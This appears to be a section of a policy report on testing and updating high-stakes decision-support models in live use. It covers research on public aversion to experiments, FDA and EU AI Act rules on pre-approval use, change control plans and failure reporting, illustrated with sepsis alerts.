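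This reply fails if the decision-maker has good evidence that one option is worse for the individual, because randomizing would then harm some people for the benefit of others. It therefore matters which decisions are randomized. Approving a few loans at random gives some applicants what they asked for, although they may be worse off if they default. Detaining a few defendants at random, when a court would otherwise have released them, would take away their liberty to improve a data set, which no amount of learning seems to justify.

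### Do people object to the experiment or to the policy?

People may accept an untested policy but object to an experiment that would show whether it works. The paper behind Meyer's lecture (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reported this pattern in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director uses either posters or badges to remind doctors how to prevent deadly infections. Some participants rated one of these policies, and others rated an experiment comparing the two. The experiment received a lower average rating for appropriateness.

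*Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) replied that more people can object to an experiment than to either policy it compares, even if nobody dislikes experiments. Suppose 30% of people cannot eat dairy and a different 30% cannot eat peanuts. A dessert containing either one is unacceptable to 30% of people, but an experiment that randomly gives each person one of the two desserts is unacceptable to 60%. Researchers should therefore compare each person's rating of the experiment with their rating of the policy they like less.

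Meyer and colleagues had asked each participant about only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues estimated the missing ratings. Across seven of the nine scenarios, the experiment scored 3.48 out of 5 and the less-liked policy 3.44, so there was no sign of aversion to the experiment. Dietvorst and colleagues argued that in the other two, the experiment itself revealed something troubling. For example, a director who tests posters against badges knows about both but withholds one from each doctor for no stated reason.

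In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) then asked 1,955 people to rate two policies and an experiment comparing them. In four of five scenarios, participants rated the experiment below even the policy they liked less. For a hospital safety checklist, the experiment averaged 3.33, compared with 3.63 for the less-liked policy. The critics had preferred two of these four scenarios, on genetic testing and retirement savings. These results largely resolve the statistical objection, although people may still have read something objectionable into the descriptions.

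Opinion was divided. Across the five scenarios, 24% of participants objected to the experiment but to neither policy. When they ranked the options, 44% put the experiment last and 37% put it first. When the experiment compared drugs at a walk-in clinic, 59% ranked it first.

In *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, Mažar (2023) reported further tests that did not find the effect. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied that the new studies differed from the originals in several ways at once. For example, participants had to rate lengthy descriptions of hospitals on six dimensions each, and may have stopped paying attention. The evidence so far suggests that some people dislike some experiments because they are experiments, but not that the public generally does.

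It is also uncertain how far these findings apply to a flawed model. Most of the scenarios compared two plausible new policies, while a hospital usually compares a new tool with its existing care. Patients who object to that comparison may distrust the tool rather than oppose the experiment, which is a reason to improve the tool or explain it better. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that the best-known scandals over experiments also arose from objections to what was being tested. In one, described in Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*, Facebook altered the emotional tone of the posts that about 700,000 users saw for a week. Making people's news feeds gloomier would have been objectionable even without an experiment.

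But fear of objections can lead to worse decisions. Aarhus BSS's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* quotes Meyer and colleagues' warning that policymakers may apply an untested policy to everyone or run their experiments in secret. Secrecy would take away what little control the people affected by the decisions have, and would probably make them angrier if they found out.

A better approach is to be open about the uncertainty. Rethinking Clinical Trials suggests telling patients that nobody knows which of two options is better and asking them to help find out. A hospital could say this about an imperfect model, provided it is true and the hospital also tells patients about the model's known failures.

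## What do regulators permit and require?

Developers who want to learn from live use need to know whether they may release an unproven tool, whether they may change it after approval, and who must report its failures. The answers depend first on whether the tool counts as a regulated product. In the United States, much decision support does not. Most high-stakes decision support will be regulated in the European Union, but in July 2026 lawmakers postponed the main rules.

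### What the FDA leaves alone

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016, Congress excluded decision support that meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from monitors and laboratory instruments.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or guidelines.
- It advises a health professional, not a patient.
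- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

The Toronto kidney model and Google's eye screening tool would both fail the first condition. A tool that reads a doctor's notes and suggests treatments, citing the guideline behind each one, could meet all four. The FDA used to treat software as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options. Under its January 2026 guidance, it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

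The developer of an excluded tool can release or change it without FDA approval and need not report its failures to the agency. This makes it easier to learn from live use, but the fourth condition relies on professionals checking recommendations when they are able to. The dermatology physicians could check a language model's sources, yet some still abandoned correct answers, so a tool can qualify for the exclusion and still cause over-reliance.

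Outside medicine, the United States has no general approval process for decision support. Lenders must obey fair-lending law, for example, but they do not need a federal licence for each new scoring model.

### TEMPO: use before authorisation

The FDA normally requires authorisation before sale for software that counts as a device. Its Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) pilot, announced in December 2025, makes an exception by letting selected manufacturers supply a device for a use the agency has not authorised while they collect data on how well it works.

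TEMPO is tied to ACCESS, a ten-year payment experiment in Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. ACCESS began in July 2026 and makes recurring payments for managing chronic conditions, with full payment only if patients' health measurably improves. A manufacturer may use its TEMPO device only within ACCESS. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* lists these conditions:

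| Area | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Early heart, kidney and metabolic disease | High blood pressure, abnormal blood fats, obesity (or overweight with excess fat around the waist), prediabetes |
| Established heart, kidney and metabolic disease | Diabetes, chronic kidney disease, cardiovascular disease caused by clogged arteries |
| Musculoskeletal | Chronic pain |
| Behavioural health | Depression, anxiety |

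According to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*, the FDA plans to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each area, or 40 in all. Each manufacturer must be based in the United States and have a finished product that poses no serious risk to patients. A clinician must supervise the treatment.

This limits the number of companies but not the number of patients. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA opens a CMS-linked side door*, the health conditions covered by ACCESS affect more than two-thirds of people in Medicare, so a single popular device could reach many patients before anyone knows whether it works. The restriction to low-risk devices protects patients more than the cap on companies does.

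#### Which rules can the FDA waive?

Manufacturers can ask the FDA not to enforce the requirement that devices be authorised before sale, or the rules for studying unapproved devices. They can also ask it to set aside its research rules on informed consent and ethics board review. The agency decides case by case, and may relax some quality management requirements.

The FDA asks applicants for evidence that their device is adequately safe and could reasonably be expected to help. Applicants should also propose performance goals, a plan for analysing patients' results, a way to limit risks and a date for seeking full authorisation. Interim reports, perhaps every six months, would cover harmful events, new risks and progress.

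ACCESS requires patient consent even when the research rules are waived. Hogan Lovells explains that organisations using a TEMPO device must obtain "enhanced consent", which means telling patients that the device is part of an FDA pilot and that the agency will receive certain data. Ordinary research consent also covers foreseeable risks and alternative treatments, which a patient would probably want to know about before relying on an unproven device.

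In *New FDA Digital Health Pilot, Same FDA Enforcement Discretion*, the law firm Morgan Lewis doubts that TEMPO will change much. Many digital health tools already fall outside FDA regulation, and only studies of devices that pose a significant risk need the agency's approval. The firm considers being able to charge for an experimental device one of the more significant benefits. Charging could pay for studies that small companies could not otherwise afford, but it also gives a company income from a product that may not work.

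#### Will the data show whether the devices work?

The information the FDA requests does not include data from a comparison group. This is a serious weakness, because people often join a programme when their readings are unusually bad, and some would improve anyway. Suppose 1,000 patients join because their blood pressure is above a limit. If 300 of them would have been below it at the next measurement without any help, a useless device would appear to have helped those 300. A manufacturer could avoid this error by first giving the device to a random half of its patients and comparing the two halves, as Penda did with its clinical officers.

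Hogan Lovells also notes that the FDA has not said how long a device may stay in the pilot, or what happens if the results are negative or inconclusive. The agency should settle both questions before many patients depend on a device, because if poor results do not lead to withdrawal, companies can use the pilot to sell unproven products.

The pilot has started slowly. On 22 July 2026, the FDA announced the first participant, Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors. Dexcom's programme gives patients and clinicians glucose data and AI-generated advice, and is intended to help screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated the programme's effectiveness for this use. In late July, the FDA listed no other participants and was still accepting applications.

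In September, Medicare announced that ACCESS would expand in 2027 to conditions including chronic lung disease and addiction (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*). The expansion does not automatically extend TEMPO to those conditions. TEMPO has only one known participant and no published results, so we cannot yet tell from it whether early use produces good evidence.

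### Testing in real-world conditions in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its main requirements on "high-risk" systems. Annex III's list of these systems includes tools that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits, and tools that help judges interpret facts and law. Annex I covers AI in regulated products, including medical devices that require an outside safety assessment.

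The high-risk requirements were due to apply to the first group from August 2026 and to the second from August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. By October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one of the standards that developers can use to show compliance, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

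The Act allows developers to test a high-risk system on real cases before putting it on the market. The 2026 amendment extended this option from Annex III systems to medical devices and some other regulated products. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* requires the developer to submit a testing plan to the national authority and register the test. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. A test may last up to six months and can be extended once for another six.

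The time limit stops developers from calling a permanent release a test, but it also restricts what they can learn. Detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1.5% requires about 22,000 patients. A hospital with 50 suitable patients a day would see about 9,000 in six months and 18,000 in a year, so it would need partners to reach 22,000 in time.

#### Consent and reversal

*Article 61* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires people to give free and informed consent before taking part. They can refuse or withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering a disadvantage. It also requires developers to explain how to ask for the system's prediction or decision to be reversed or disregarded.

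These rights suit loan decisions better than medical emergencies. A lender can reconsider an application it refused on bad advice, but a hospital cannot undo a delay in treating sepsis. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60* includes an exception to consent for law enforcement when asking would make the test impossible, but no similar exception for patients too ill to answer. EU medical device law allows some emergency studies to begin before consent, and the Act leaves that law in force, but it is not obvious how hospitals should combine the two.

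It is also unclear whether these rules cover a silent trial. The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory or simulation. A silent trial uses real cases, but nobody uses the output for its intended purpose. If regulators treated it as real-world testing, a hospital might need every patient's consent for a test that cannot affect their care. This would discourage one of the safest ways to find failures, so the European Commission should clarify whether the rules apply.

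Some developers may prefer a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which they test a system under an authority's supervision. Each EU country must have access to at least one by August 2027. The UK runs a similar programme, the AI Airlock, for medical AI.

#### An incentive to release early

Until the high-risk requirements take effect, the AI Act does not require a lender to test a credit model before releasing it, although data protection and other laws still apply. Under the amendment, a developer that has lawfully put even one unit of a credit-scoring system on the EU market before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

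This avoids forcing hospitals and lenders to abandon working tools immediately. But it gives developers a reason to release a system just before the deadline and then not make the improvements that early release was supposed to make possible. A developer that discovers a serious design fault in 2028 may face a full assessment only if it fixes the fault.

### Changing a model after approval

Approval usually applies to one version of a product, and a significant change requires another review. This works for a hip implant, but if each update to a model is delayed for months, the model may become outdated as patients or medical practice change.

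Since 2022, US law has let the FDA approve some future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the developer first describes the intended changes, such as retraining on new patients or adapting the model to another scanner. It then explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another.

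The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The developer can then release an update without applying again if it fits the plan and passes the plan's tests. The developer does not release a version that fails those tests. The developer also cannot use the plan to give the device a new purpose, such as turning a sepsis alert into a stroke alert.

How well such a plan works depends on its tests. Suppose an alert catches 60% of sepsis cases, and its plan allows that rate to fall by up to one percentage point from each monthly version to the next. After a year, the alert could catch only 48% of cases, even though every version passed. Comparing each version with the originally approved one would prevent this.

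Small test sets also make it hard to detect a decline in performance. The University of Michigan had about 335 sepsis cases a month in the evaluation of the second version of Epic's sepsis model. With that many cases, a measured catch rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 5 points, so one month's data could not reliably show a two-point drop. A year's data would reduce the margin to about 1.5 points, but some of the cases would be old, and the developer could not also train on the cases used for testing.

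EU law has a similar mechanism. A substantial modification to a high-risk system normally requires a new assessment, but if the system continues to learn after release, changes that the developer specified in the original assessment do not count as substantial. Medical device law has its own rules on changes, so a developer may have to satisfy both sets of rules.

*ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) reports that ATA Action, a US telemedicine trade group, called for change control plans in its October 2026 comments on an FDA discussion paper about generative AI. These plans are harder to write for tools built on another company's language model, because a medical developer cannot describe in advance what OpenAI or Google will change in its next model. The developer can specify the tests a replacement must pass and keep using the old model until a replacement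 passes, provided the supplier still offers the old one.

### Who must report a failure?

In the United States, a device manufacturer generally has 30 days to tell the FDA about a death or serious injury that its product may have caused or contributed to. It must also report malfunctions that would likely cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. They must also report serious injuries, normally to the manufacturer.

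The EU's AI Act gives the main duty to the developer, which it calls the provider. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets these deadlines for reporting to the national authority:

| Type of incident | Latest report after becoming aware |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

The developer may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate and correct the problem, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

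A hospital or lender that uses a system must also tell the developer immediately about a serious incident. The Commission's draft guidance interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). If the hospital or lender cannot reach the developer or gets no answer within 24 hours, it takes on the developer's reporting duties (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked 30*). A small clinic could therefore have to report a fault in software it did not build and cannot inspect.

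Medical devices are partly exempt from the AI Act's incident reporting rules. Their manufacturers already report deaths and injuries under device law, so the Act requires them to report only breaches of fundamental rights, such as unlawful discrimination.

#### Failures that are not incidents

Reporting rules work best when someone can link a particular harm to the tool, but many failures of decision support are hard to link in this way. If Michigan's alert went from catching 60% of sepsis cases to 50%, it would miss about 33 more patients a month. Each would look like one of the 134 patients it already missed every month, and doctors would recognise sepsis in some of them without the alert. Staff might have no particular incident to report, even though the tool had become considerably worse.

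The AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to monitor them for as long as they are in use, collecting and analysing performance data under a written plan. Lawmakers had intended to prescribe a standard template for the plan, but the 2026 amendment made the template voluntary. The Commission must publish it, with guidance, by 2 September 2027. Flexibility makes sense because a credit model and a sepsis alert need such different checks, but it could allow a developer to collect data only on problems that users report. The Commission should use its guidance to ask for evidence from cases that nobody reported.

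The Act's chapter on monitoring and incidents has applied in general since August 2026. But its duties concern high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, so developers should expect the duties to begin only then.

### A sepsis alert retrained every month

A sepsis alert that its developer retrains every month is hard to fit into the US exclusion for decision support, because a nurse who has to act quickly has little time to review the reasons for a score. In 2022, the FDA gave software that warns staff of a life-threatening condition such as sepsis as an example of a device. EU device law classifies software that informs diagnosis or treatment as at least moderate risk. That classification requires an outside assessment, which makes the alert high-risk under the AI Act.

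| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| May a hospital use it before approval? | In a clinical study, but not through TEMPO | In a clinical study under device law; the AI Act also allows time-limited testing |
| May it change every month? | Yes, within an approved change control plan | Yes, if the original assessment covered the changes and device law also allows them |
| Who reports failures? | The manufacturer, and the hospital for deaths and serious injuries | The manufacturer under device law; the AI Act adds breaches of fundamental rights |

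TEMPO is unavailable because it covers outpatients with chronic conditions and excludes devices that could pose a serious risk. Early live use is therefore easiest where mistakes do the least damage. This is sensible, but TEMPO will produce no evidence about the emergencies in which a good alert could save the most lives. Legal classification also doesn't guarantee what happens in practice. The first version of Epic's alert reached hundreds of US hospitals without FDA authorisation.

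In the EU, if the alert is on the market before 2 August 2028, the AI Act's high-risk requirements will apply to it only after a significant change to its design. Retraining the same kind of model on new patients may not count as significant, but adding doctors' notes as a new input probably would. A developer that retrains every month will need to decide, preferably with the regulator's agreement, when small changes add up to a significant one.

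Monthly retraining can also destroy evidence. If a patient dies in March and the hospital links the death to the model in May, the developer may have replaced the model twice by then. The developer should keep every released version and record the inputs and alert threshold used in each hospital, so that investigators can run the patient's data through the model in use at the time.
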